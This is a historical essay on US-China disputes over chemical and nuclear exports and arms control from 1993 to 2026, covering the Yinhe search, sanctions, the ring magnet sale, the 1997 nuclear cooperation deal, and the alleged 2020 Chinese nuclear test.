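Einhorn attributed the mistake to reliance on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Analysts obtained it, saw the chemicals listed, and concluded with complete confidence that they were aboard. In the review that followed, officials consulted shipping companies, which found it "hysterical" that anyone had treated a manifest as proof, since listed goods often never arrive at the dock. The intelligence agencies later concluded that the chemicals had been meant for the *Yinhe* but had missed it.

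Tkacik's account suggests that the manifest confirmed an earlier report. When the *Yinhe* called at Singapore, customs officers found the suspect container on the manifest and asked to see it. The captain agreed, but the crew had packed the containers so tightly that nobody could open the doors. The officers shone flashlights into the hold and gave up.

McCurry said that the original information had come from "a number of credible sources", but the evidence may have been weaker than that suggests. An order, a shipping booking and a manifest would all match even if the goods were still in a warehouse, and none of the published accounts mentions anyone who saw the chemicals being loaded.

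In September 1993 some officials still insisted that the chemicals had been on the ship and that someone had secretly unloaded or dumped them. This is hard to reconcile with the surveillance, since the United States had tracked the ship from Dalian and US military attachés had watched it for 12 hours in Jakarta. However, one senior official conceded that nobody could follow a ship minute by minute. Tkacik's colleagues also wondered whether China had planted the story to embarrass them, and he could never rule it out.

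Di Hua, a former Chinese missile engineer at Stanford University, gave a different version in a paper described by the Stanford University News Service (1994). His sources in China told him that the chemicals had been on the loading list, but that Chinese customs stopped them after Beijing intercepted an American agent's report. This account is favorable to Beijing and relies on unnamed sources. Still, he and Einhorn agree that somebody in China had intended to ship the chemicals. The agencies were therefore probably right that the chemicals had been ordered, but wrong that the Yinhe was carrying them.

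Di thought Washington should have warned Beijing privately before the ship sailed, instead of waiting and then going public. Washington did wait on purpose, but it was Beijing that publicised the dispute in early August. The CIA's worry about losing evidence made sense if the aim was to catch China in the act, but a warning while the ship was still in port might have been enough to keep the chemicals out of Iran.

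### What the mistake cost

China's Foreign Ministry issued a statement on 4 September, excerpted in the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012). The ministry said that China did not make chemical weapons or export chemicals for that purpose, and that the government had "clear-cut orders" against exporting the two chemicals to certain regions. It also accused the United States of "hegemonism and power politics" and demanded a public apology and compensation.

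COSCO, which owned the ship, put its lost revenue and the damage to its reputation at $12.93 million and threatened to sue. McCurry called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise. The State Department rejected the claim on the grounds that China had consented to the search and that Washington had said beforehand it would accept no financial liability.

Beijing also used the error to attack the missile sanctions that Washington had imposed eleven days before. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* observed that Chinese officials and journalists described the two accusations in the same language, to suggest that American intelligence could also be wrong about Pakistan's M-11s. The M-11 accusation was much better founded, but outsiders could not check the secret evidence for it, and they had just seen another confident American claim proved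 wrong. Einhorn said that for several years, whenever he brought the Chinese an accusation to investigate, they told him to "remember the Yinhe".

Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried that the episode would make everyone "super-cautious", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. A senior official told the newspaper that he didn't give "a good goddamn" whether the chemicals had been aboard, because what mattered was showing that Washington would act. It is hard to see how a failed search could have done that. Gates's fear was not fully borne out. The Los Angeles Times' *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China* reported that some months later Saudi inspectors searched another ship with cargo from China and found banned chemicals, this time without a diplomatic confrontation.

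The *Yinhe* case supports a fairly narrow lesson, that an accuser should claim only what its evidence supports. Washington claimed that particular goods were on the ship, but could show only that someone had listed them for the voyage. Weeks of argument persuaded neither government. The search settled the matter in about a week because both sides examined the same cargo with a third country present, though it did not establish what other Chinese ships were carrying. A similar inspection would be much harder to arrange for a pledge about AI.

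### Sales to Iran and the sanctions of 1997

In November 1995 Bruce Riedel, a Pentagon official, told a House committee that Chinese firms had supplied Iran with some ingredients for chemical weapons and had helped it build chemical plants. American officials knew some of the Chinese middlemen but not the manufacturer, and they lost track of the chemicals at the Iranian port. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* quotes one official as saying, "They go into Bandar Abbas and disappear." The Project, Milhollin's organisation, thought Washington might be reluctant to confront China again without conclusive evidence.

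Meanwhile, China was completing its entry into the Chemical Weapons Convention. It had complained during the negotiations that inspections would reach far too many civilian plants, and Foreign Minister Qian Qichen still criticised the verification provisions when he signed the text. The legislature approved the convention in December 1996, and China ratified it on 25 April 1997, just in time to become an original party.

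Two weeks before that date, Einhorn told the U.S. Senate hearing that he saw a "disconnect" between this commitment and what Chinese firms were doing. The firms had sent Iran ingredients, production equipment and technology, and he expected Iran to use them for weapons. He said that, at a minimum, China's export controls were not working well enough for the country to meet its coming obligations.

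On 21 May 1997, 26 days after the ratification, Washington sanctioned five Chinese citizens, two Chinese companies and a Hong Kong company. In a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Sanctions Against Chinese & Hong Kong Individuals and Firms* (1997), the State Department said they had knowingly and materially helped Iran's chemical weapons programme. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said there was no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. This accusation was more careful than the one in 1993 because it named particular traders and left Beijing room to act against them.

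Beijing nevertheless called the sanctions "totally groundless", and the two companies denied the charges. There was no ship to search, so outsiders had to rely on one side's word or the other's.

The penalties barred the offenders from selling to the US government and banned imports from them. They affected only about $2 million of trade a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *US Applies Sanctions Chemical Sales* (1997). A senior official said the penalties followed years of dialogue with China about these exports. They came eighteen months after Riedel publicly described the sales. The talks may have caused some of that delay, but the search for proof or caution after the *Yinhe* may also have contributed.

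### New rules, familiar traders

China tightened its rules in stages. In December 1995 it issued regulations covering exports of all the chemicals on the convention's lists. In December 1997, seven months after the American sanctions, it required exporters of weapons-related chemicals to get approval from three ministries.

A gap remained because the convention's lists are shorter than those of the Australia Group, an informal body of governments that coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports. China was not a member. In May 1998, a British newspaper reported that a Chinese state company had sold Iran 500 tons of phosphorus pentasulphide, which can be used to make the nerve agent VX. Iran denied the report. The chemical was on the Australia Group's list but not the convention's, so governments could judge the same sale by different standards.

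In June 1998, the month Clinton visited Beijing, China began to control exports of 10 of the 20 chemicals that only the Australia Group had controlled. In October 2002 it added 10 more and began to license exports of related equipment and technology. Foreign buyers now had to guarantee that they would not use the goods for chemical weapons or pass them on without Beijing's consent. These were real gains, though the record does not show how much the talks, the sanctions and the convention each contributed.

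Washington repeatedly sanctioned some of the same traders. It penalised Jiangsu Yongli, one of the two companies sanctioned in 1997, again in June 2001 and July 2002. By the Arms Control Association's count, the July round was the fourth time since 1997 that Washington had charged Q.C. Chen, one of the five individuals sanctioned that year. China's Foreign Ministry said in 2001 that the companies were doing normal chemical trade and that China controlled its exports according to the convention's lists. The American complaint in January 2002 concerned equipment on the Australia Group's list, so the two governments were still applying different standards.

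The 1997 penalties lasted much longer than the one year stated in early reports. Washington did not waive them for the two companies until February 2015 (Federal Register 2015), so years of further talks with China had not removed its option to keep the penalties in place.

The convention subjected China to the kind of outside checks that Beijing had resisted in 1992. International inspectors had made 710 visits to China by March 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Those visits cannot show what Iran did with what it bought from China. American agencies accused Iran of keeping a chemical stockpile between 1997 and 2003, but largely changed that assessment afterwards, according to NTI's *Iran Chemical Overview*. The convention lets a member request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state, a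 formal version of what the two governments improvised at Dammam. No member has used a challenge inspection to test the accusations against Iran.

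## Ring magnets, reactors and China's pledges on nuclear exports, 1996 to 1998

China helped Pakistan with nuclear weapons as well as missiles. It probably provided more than the weapon design and enriched uranium that Einhorn described to the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast. The Congressional Research Service's 1996 study collected further reports from the press and Western intelligence of a design for a 25-kiloton bomb, Chinese scientists at Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant in Kahuta, and a 1986 sale of tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase a bomb's explosive power.

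Chinese leaders denied giving such help. Premier Zhao Ziyang said at a White House dinner in January 1984 that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that monitored nuclear programmes, later listed statements like his alongside China's exports in a table covering 1981 to 1997. Ashcroft (1998) put the table on the record in a speech to the Senate, *China's Proliferation Activity*.

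On 31 December 1991, ten weeks before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), China signed a $500 million contract to build Pakistan a 300-megawatt power reactor at Chashma. Germany and France had refused to sell one. Pakistan accepted international safeguards on this reactor but not on its whole nuclear programme. The NPT allowed such a sale, and the contract later limited what China would concede.

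American officials were unsure whether China had stopped helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in 1992. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote in its report for 1995 that China "may have continued to assist" Pakistan's unsafeguarded programme. The ring magnets gave Washington a specific case of suspected assistance.

### A sale worth $70,000

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. To raise that share, engineers turn uranium into a gas and spin it very fast in tall cylinders called centrifuges. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and the gas near the centre becomes a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through many of them. A ring magnet in the bearing at the top of each cylinder holds the cylinder steady without touching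 it, which keeps friction low.

In February 1996 the *Washington Times* disclosed intelligence reports that the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation had sent 5,000 of these magnets to Kahuta. They reportedly arrived in three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995 and cost about $70,000 in total.

The price was trivial, but the buyer was the laboratory of A.Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, and international inspectors had no access to the laboratory's plant. China had also joined the NPT by then, so it could no longer say it had made no promises. If Beijing had wilfully helped Pakistan's bomb programme, the 1994 law on Export-Import Bank financing would cut off loans for American sales to all of China. Lilley, the former ambassador, complained to the U.S. Senate in 1997 that the law put $10 billion or $20 billion of loans at risk over a tiny transaction.

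Boeing and Westinghouse told the White House that sanctions would hurt their business in China. At the end of February, Secretary of State Christopher told the bank to suspend new financing for a month while he sought more information. In March, China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan to influence the island's presidential election, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers. Einhorn flew to Beijing during this confrontation to discuss the ring magnets.

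He went to China about six times a year, usually to accuse a Chinese firm of an improper export, and Chinese officials called him "the Dentist". They sometimes answered an accusation by talking for an hour or more about American arms sales to Taiwan. Vice Foreign Minister Li Zhaoxing did not deny the magnet sale but called it peaceful cooperation. In March, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China had never sold Pakistan any nuclear technology or equipment. That was untrue, since China's own news agency had reported the Chashma contract.

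Christopher raised the matter with Foreign Minister Qian Qichen in The Hague on 19 April without settling it. He needed Chinese support that spring for peace talks on Korea, which gave him a reason not to press too hard. On 10 May the State Department announced a settlement, and the next day China's Foreign Ministry said publicly that China would "not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities".

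### Did Washington impose sanctions?

Einhorn recalled in 2019 that the case had led to "pretty strong sanctions", with China cut off from Export-Import Bank loans for about three months. The Congressional Research Service reported four months after the settlement that the administration had decided sanctions were not warranted. Einhorn's 1997 Senate testimony reconciles the two accounts. For three months, he said, the government "consciously acted as if sanctions were in effect", but it never made the finding that would have triggered them by law.

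The freeze was somewhat milder than Einhorn remembered. It lasted about ten weeks, from the end of February to 10 May, and in mid-April the bank approved a loan guarantee for a sale of Boeing aircraft.

The missing verdict depended on what the Chinese government had known about the sale. CIA Director John Deutch reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved it, and Defense Secretary William Perry reportedly agreed. Officials from the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the trade representative's office replied that the proof was weak. Their agencies existed partly to promote trade, but their objection had merit, because "officials at some level" could mean managers of a state company, and the law required proof that the government itself had acted wilfully.

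Einhorn thought it credible that senior Chinese leaders had not known about the sale. The magnets were cheap and simple, and China's export system treated them as ordinary commercial goods. When Senator Levin pressed him, he corrected himself, saying that the US government had been unable to establish wilful help by Beijing but had not concluded that Beijing was innocent. By 2019 he was more confident, citing "pretty reliable information" that the central authorities had been unaware of the sale.

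Chinese denials could not settle the question. Einhorn said that a Chinese diplomat told him over a beer in Hawaii that many of the American accusations the diplomat had rejected as baseless were accurate, and that another agency had instructed him to reject them. China told Washington that it had removed and punished the head of the firm that sold the magnets, but the Americans never learned what the punishment was.

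### What the May 1996 pledge covered

China's public pledge was a single sentence that did not mention ring magnets. China had refused American requests to promise publicly that it would sell no sensitive technology to countries with suspected weapons programmes. Under Secretary of State Peter Tarnoff told Congress that the United States had "absolutely binding assurances" covering the magnets, but said the record consisted mainly of conversations.

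The safeguards rules China had already accepted applied to listed nuclear goods, and a magnet is also an ordinary industrial part. The new pledge concerned where goods went, so it could cover anything that helped an uninspected plant. By February 1998, American officials were confident that China also understood the pledge to cover technology and information.

Within months another report put the pledge in doubt. According to Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*, Chinese technicians were reportedly preparing in September 1996 to install a high-temperature furnace in Pakistan. Such furnaces can mould uranium or plutonium. The firm that had supplied the magnets allegedly sold the furnace too, and according to a leaked CIA report, officials planned to submit false papers about its destination. The *Washington Post* reported that the equipment was meant for an uninspected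 reactor at Khushab. The State Department said in October that it had not concluded that China had broken its pledge.

If the leaked report was right, the sale looks very much like a breach. Einhorn, again describing what the government could prove, told the Senate six months later that Washington had raised "certain activities" with Beijing but had no basis for finding a violation.

### The agreement of 1985

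China had a strong commercial reason to improve its record on nuclear exports, because it wanted to buy American reactors. The two governments had signed an agreement in July 1985 that would have allowed the sales. After officials initialed an early text in Beijing in April 1984, the Reagan administration asked for clearer assurances about Chinese exports. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing*, the Chinese gave more assurances but declined to write them down, and the administration would not tell Congress what they were.

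Congress let the agreement stand but barred its use until a president certified China's conduct. After the Tiananmen killings, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and added another condition. Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made the certification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, almost 13 years passed before the agreement took effect.

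The delay was justified. Paul Leventhal, president of the Nuclear Control Institute, testified that China was secretly building a reactor in Algeria while it negotiated the 1985 agreement, and that the reactor was outside safeguards and able to make plutonium (House Committee on International Relations, *Implementation of the U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 1998). Meanwhile, the American negotiator assured Congress that he was satisfied with China's policies.

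### The bargain of October 1997

The Clinton administration began negotiating in early 1995 over what China would have to do to earn the certification. The talks became urgent in 1997, when President Jiang Zemin was due in Washington for the first visit by a Chinese president since Tiananmen. The White House wanted agreements to announce, and by September the one Einhorn was negotiating was the only one left. He flew to Beijing three weeks in a row. The talks ended on 29 October, the day the presidents met.

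Einhorn's delegation also met Chinese nuclear energy officials, who wanted American reactors. He believed they lobbied their own leaders to accept the terms. The prospect of buying reactors gave these officials a reason to take Washington's side, whereas sanctions gave no Chinese agency such a reason.

China promised to begin no new nuclear cooperation with Iran and to finish two small existing projects soon. It cancelled a plant at Isfahan that would have converted uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, and gave up the sale of two power reactors. All of this trade was lawful and under safeguards. Einhorn thought the reactors alone could have been worth more than $1 billion.

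Einhorn had placed less value on the reactor concession before the deal. In April 1997 he told the Senate that China had suspended the reactor sale in 1995, probably because of problems with the site and the financing. China may therefore have given up a project that was already failing. Representative Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, asked why China had only "suspended" the reactor sale when it had cancelled the conversion plant, and Einhorn guessed that it was a polite way of telling the Iranians no. The conversion plant was probably the more valuable concession.

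China did not publicly acknowledge the promise. According to a Wisconsin Project collection of Chinese statements, a spokesman said the day before the summit that the fight against proliferation should not affect peaceful nuclear cooperation. Four days after the summit, another spokesman said that "the question of assurance does not exist" and that China had no nuclear cooperation with Iran. At the time, China was still finishing projects there.

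China was more open about its export controls, and the State Department's *China's Record on Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (1998) lists the steps it took. In May 1997 China's cabinet issued interim rules on nuclear goods and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with nuclear uses. In September it published full regulations for nuclear exports, with the same control list as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In October China joined the Zangger Committee, a group of exporters that agree on which goods require safeguards under the NPT. China also promised final rules for dual-use goods, which included ring magnets, by mid-1998.

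Washington did not get China to require full-scope safeguards, a rule that limits nuclear sales to countries that open all their nuclear plants to inspectors. Every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had accepted that rule. China refused because it would have had to abandon the reactor at Chashma. The Americans did not insist, since neither the NPT nor the law on certification required China to adopt the rule.

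### The argument over certification

Clinton signed the certification on 12 January 1998. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, Clinton (1998) wrote that China had given "clear and unequivocal assurances" that it was not helping any non-nuclear state to get nuclear explosives and would not do so. He certified that China had given these assurances, as the law of 1990 required, and separately found no legal bar to cooperation. Congress had set a test that a government with a poor record could pass by making the right promises. Senator Ashcroft later said, incorrectly, that Clinton had certified that China was not helping anyone.

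Einhorn defended the decision before the House committee on 4 February. In his prepared text, *Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*, he said that Washington knew of no equipment or material that Chinese firms had sent to Pakistan's unsafeguarded programme since May 1996. He conceded that China was still exporting missile parts and chemicals of concern, but said that making the agreement depend on those exports too would be "moving the goalposts". He argued that Chinese leaders had made hard choices expecting a reward, and would have little reason to make more if Washington withheld it. He also opposed waiting another year for a longer track record, because China was already buying reactors from France, Russia and Canada, none of which would bargain as hard over proliferation.

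Benjamin Gilman, the New York Republican who chaired the House Committee on International Relations, entered the Nuclear Control Institute's table into the record of that hearing. The table makes a strong case against trusting Chinese statements, but it has much less on the period after May 1996. Its main evidence for that period is a CIA report that China was Pakistan's "primary source of nuclear-related equipment and technology" in the second half of 1996. That could be true without any breach, because China was building a large safeguarded reactor there, so the furnace would have been better evidence.

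Leventhal had a more specific worry about heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. China supplied it to Pakistan's safeguarded power reactor near Karachi. By his institute's estimate, China was sending about 4 tons a year more than that reactor needed, while the uninspected reactor at Khushab required 5 to 15 tons to start. At that rate, Pakistan could have saved up enough in 15 months to four years. When Gilman asked about this, Einhorn said direct Chinese supply to Khushab would be grounds for halting cooperation, but that if Pakistan diverted the material, Washington would talk to China about stricter precautions. Khushab started up in 1998, and the source of its heavy water has never become publicly clear.

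Leventhal wanted Congress to delay nuclear trade for at least a year and to require the president to recertify China before each major export. Robert Gallucci, a former assistant secretary of state, also wanted full-scope safeguards but thought it wrong to add demands at the end of a negotiation. He expected China to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group eventually. Kenneth Adelman, who had supported the agreement as Reagan's arms control director, told the committee that he had been disappointed in the years since and that China had not earned it.

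Congress would probably have needed a two-thirds vote in both houses to block the agreement, since Clinton could veto a resolution of disapproval. It passed no such resolution, and the agreement took effect in March 1998.

### Iran after the pledge

That same month, newspapers reported that American intelligence had discovered secret talks about selling hundreds of tons of anhydrous hydrogen fluoride, which is used to make uranium gas, to Iran's nuclear research centre at Isfahan. China stopped the sale when Washington complained.

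Ashcroft called this proof that China had broken its October promise, and asked how many other deals had gone undetected. The administration called it a success because China had acted faster than in the past. Both had a case. Less than five months after the pledge, someone in China was negotiating to supply a chemical for a process that the pledge was meant to keep from Iran. But Iran didn't get the chemical, and American diplomats had a specific commitment to cite, whereas in 1996 they had spent three months arguing about magnets that had already arrived.

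The pledge came too late to stop the conversion plant, because China had already handed over the blueprints and Iran used them to build the plant itself. Einhorn said the Iranians later sued the Chinese for breach of contract, which he took as confirmation that China had cut them off. An Iranian lawsuit is better evidence than a Chinese assurance, since Iran had no interest in making China look cooperative. The deal seems to have ended China's role as Iran's main nuclear supplier.

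### The nuclear tests of 1998

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and Pakistan responded about two weeks later by testing six. Chinese transfers from before 1992 had helped make Pakistan's tests possible. Washington now wanted China's help in restraining both countries.

It got that help quickly. The foreign ministers of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council met in Geneva in early June. Einhorn and his Chinese counterpart stayed up all night drafting the joint statement and then persuaded the other three delegations to accept it. The two governments also worked closely together on Security Council Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests and called on India and Pakistan to stop developing nuclear weapons.

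Einhorn saw this as a result of the contacts built up over the previous years. Chinese diplomats had known almost nothing about nonproliferation before 1992, he said, but had since become highly professional. He also thought China's main motive was to hold back India, its rival, and that it worried much less about Pakistan. China gave up very little by condemning tests that had already happened. The episode shows that the two governments could work together quickly when their interests matched, but it is a weaker test of China's earlier pledges than the hydrogen fluoride case.

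After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Beijing broke off nonproliferation talks for sixteen months. Einhorn said that China's conduct on exports generally improved or worsened with the relationship, and that it often got worse after a large arms sale to Taiwan.

### More reactors for Pakistan

Gallucci was right that China would join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It joined in May 2004, and the Congressional Research Service still counts it as a participant. As a member, China became subject to the full-scope safeguards rule it had refused in 1997, and Pakistan still did not meet that rule.

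China kept selling reactors to Pakistan anyway. It agreed to build a second one at Chashma shortly before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It later added a third and a fourth, arguing that its older agreement with Pakistan covered them. Washington disagreed, but weakened its own objection in 2008 by persuading the group to exempt India from the same rule. China later built two much larger reactors near Karachi, which began operating in 2021 and 2022, and construction of a fifth unit at Chashma started at the end of 2024.

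These reactors are under safeguards, so they do not break the pledge of May 1996. But Einhorn had told the House committee he hoped China might adopt full-scope safeguards once it finished the single reactor then under construction, and that hope was not met. Gilman had wanted China to join the suppliers' group before certification. If Beijing had agreed, the later reactors would have been harder to justify. But it had told the Americans that it would not give up Chashma, and it might have kept its Iranian contracts rather than join.

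China's more dangerous exports to Pakistan seem to have declined. The Wisconsin Project, which had spent decades criticising Chinese exports, testified in *Hearing on "China's Nuclear Forces"* that the most significant transfers by the government and leading state companies took place in the 1980s and early 1990s, and that they became building blocks for other countries' weapons programmes. The pledges of 1996 and 1997 could not undo those transfers.

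### The leverage that remained

The offer to lift the ban on nuclear trade had helped to win the Iran pledge and the new export controls. Once Clinton had issued the certification, he could no longer use that offer to obtain full-scope safeguards. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, doubted that it had ever been a strong incentive. He said China could buy French reactors if it lost access to American ones, and he suggested threatening a small part of China's trade privileges instead.

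The agreement made China eligible for American nuclear exports but did not guarantee any, and Washington could refuse or revoke the licence for each sale. American inspectors could visit sites where China used American equipment. The agreement also left the laws on missile and chemical sanctions unchanged. Gilman asked why anyone should believe that the government would halt nuclear trade once companies had contracts to protect. Einhorn pointed to the bank freeze of 1996, which had also hurt American exporters.

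Later events gave each man some support. Westinghouse did not sign a contract for reactors in China until 2007, so the one-year delay that Leventhal wanted would probably have cost the company little. The contract also transferred the technology behind the design, which Washington cannot take back. But Washington still had its licensing power in October 2018, when the Trump administration sharply restricted nuclear exports to China because it feared the Chinese were diverting civilian technology to military use.

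## China's own nuclear weapons: the test ban and the talks on arsenals, 1996 to 2026

Talks about China's own weapons require more of Beijing than the export disputes did, because they concern what China may test and build rather than what it sells to other countries. In thirty years they have produced one treaty that both the United States and China signed, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, and no limit on the number of Chinese warheads.

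### How China came to sign the test ban

By 1996 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45. Designers use tests to find out whether a new warhead works and how small they can make it, so a ban that stopped everyone at once left China with much less data than the United States. Steve Andreasen, who handled defence policy and arms control on the National Security Council staff from 1993 to 2001, thinks Beijing had more to lose than any other nuclear-armed state. He explained why China agreed to the ban anyway in *Three lessons for limiting China's nuclear arms* (Star Tribune, 2023).

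By Andreasen's account, the Clinton administration spent four months deciding what it wanted. Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, ordered a review of which countries had to take part, where they might negotiate and what the treaty should contain. The review was completed in July 1993, and within two weeks Clinton sent a delegation to Beijing from the White House, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State, Defense and Energy Departments. Nobody could be sure that the Chinese would receive the delegation, but they did, and Andreasen describes a genuine exchange about how to begin. The two governments kept consulting for three years, in person and by letter, at every level from the presidents down to the ambassadors who led the negotiations, Stephen Ledogar and Sha Zukang.

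Andreasen thinks the choice of venue helped. China felt it lacked experience in a subject the Americans and Russians had negotiated for decades, and the United States agreed to use the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which China had joined in 1980. China also did not want to stand alone against a treaty that the American, Russian and French presidents all supported. The Chinese military disliked the project, so the Americans had to persuade the political leaders above it.

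Andreasen was urging the Biden administration to try the same method on China's arsenal, so he had some reason to stress what diplomacy achieved. China kept testing during the negotiations until July 1996, two months before it became the second country to sign the test ban, after the United States. Its weapons designers may by then have finished the tests they most needed.

Neither country has ratified the treaty. The US Senate voted it down in October 1999, and China has never completed ratification. The treaty cannot enter into force unless both ratify it, so for now the ban depends on voluntary restraint. The United States has observed a moratorium since 1992. In July 2026, China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked thirty years of China's moratorium, praising the country's "restraint, reliability, and responsibility". Signing the treaty made a test politically damaging for either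 government, but it did not bind them as ratification would have.

### The alleged test of June 2020

On 30 October 2025, minutes before landing in South Korea to meet Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, as The Nightly's *Trump and Xi ease off the trade war* reported. Three months later, his administration accused China of having already tested.

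On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. (The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tons.) *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty. A State Department report in 2019 had expressed only "concerns".

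DiNanno said that China had concealed the test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock passes into the surrounding rock and distant instruments record a weaker tremor. According to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026), American officials relied on a recording from the Makanchi seismic station in Kazakhstan. They put the tremor's magnitude at about 2.75.

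Independent specialists confirmed that the ground had moved but did not confirm that a nuclear device was the cause. Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban treaty's monitoring organisation, said its network had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart. Both were far below about 500 tons, the level at which the network can reliably identify explosions. Floyd concluded that nobody could determine their cause with confidence from this data alone. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) adds that his organisation placed both events more than 100 km from Lop Nur, China's old test site.

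The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal from the Lop Nur region at the right minute, but could not locate it precisely. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves. Explosions tend to produce that pattern because they push outwards in every direction, while most earthquakes involve rock sliding past rock. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

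Satellite pictures show new drilling, housing and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur, but a review by the Center for Strategic and International Studies found nothing conclusive for or against the charge, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted eleven days after DiNanno's speech that no other government had confirmed the charge, though it fitted earlier speculation by outside experts.

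American officials later told the *Wall Street Journal* that the explosion had a yield of 10 tons, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). How useful the test would have been to China depends on whether that is the apparent yield or the true one. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies study, which found that decoupling in rock, as opposed to salt, could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. China's known underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. If 10 tons was the apparent yield, the true yield could have been 200 to 400 tons, which would match DiNanno's "hundreds of tons". According to the study, tests of that size could help a country improve its implosion designs and try out compact warheads. If the true yield was 10 tons, the test would have been useful mainly for safety checks and simple low-yield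 devices.

China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The timing makes that reply somewhat more plausible, since Trump had announced American tests before his officials presented their evidence. But the State Department had raised suspicions about Lop Nur six years before Trump's announcement, so it did not invent the concern to justify new tests. The public evidence is consistent with a small nuclear explosion but falls well short of proving one.

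As with the *Yinhe* before the joint search, outsiders are judging an American claim that rests partly on secret intelligence. The test ban treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. By declining to ratify it, the United States kept its legal freedom to test but gave up the chance to demand an inspection of Lop Nur. China avoided such an inspection by also declining to ratify, but it now has no formal way to rebut the claim.

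### Why limits on arsenals are harder to agree

A test ban holds every country to zero tests, but a limit on arsenals needs a figure for each country, and the three largest arsenals are very unequal. The Pentagon estimates that China has more than 600 warheads and that the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Kurdistan24's *Trump Says Xi Responded ‘Very Positively’ to Potential U.S.-China-Russia Nuclear Deal*. Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* (2026) also put China's total at more than 600 in November 2026.

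The United States and Russia therefore each have roughly eight times as many warheads as China, which makes any simple rule for limiting arsenals difficult. A freeze would lock China into its present inferiority. An equal ceiling near the American level would encourage China to build more than 4,000 additional warheads, while a ceiling near the Chinese level would require the United States and Russia to scrap almost nine-tenths of theirs.

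Beijing answers that the larger nuclear powers must cut first. In February 2025 Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said Russia and the United States should make "drastic and substantive cuts" and so create the conditions for others to join, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Is Open to Nuclear Talks*. Chinese officials had made much the same argument about nonproliferation in the 1980s. The relative sizes of the arsenals support China's position, but China does not specify how deep the cuts must be. Washington and Moscow therefore cannot tell what would bring China into talks, and China can keep building while it waits.

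Andreasen writes that China's military also believes the transparency built into arms control works against China's security. A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to strike back after one, so it needs some of its weapons to survive. If a surprise attack destroyed nine-tenths of either country's arsenal, the United States would have about 500 warheads left and China about 60, some of which missile defences might stop. Knowing how many weapons China had, and where, would make it easier for an enemy to plan such an attack. Inspections of American missiles reduce the United States' protection much less.

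American plans make this fear more reasonable. In January 2025 Trump announced the "Golden Dome", a large expansion of missile defences, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and campaigns for disarmament, argues that new interceptors will make it harder for any country to reduce offensive weapons. In Arms Control Today's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026), he writes that China is expanding its arsenal to make sure it can still retaliate.

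Beijing has instead proposed that the nuclear-armed states promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. Such an agreement would suit China because it would not require inspections or warhead counts. For the same reason, Washington could not tell whether China would keep its promise until a war had begun.

American officials read the buildup less charitably. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told the Geneva conference in February 2026 that China had expanded its arsenal "deliberately, and without constraint", and might reach parity within four or five years. People familiar with American intelligence told CNN that the alleged 2020 test could be part of an effort to reach "peer status" with Russia and the United States, according to ExchangeMonitor's *US intelligence* (2026).

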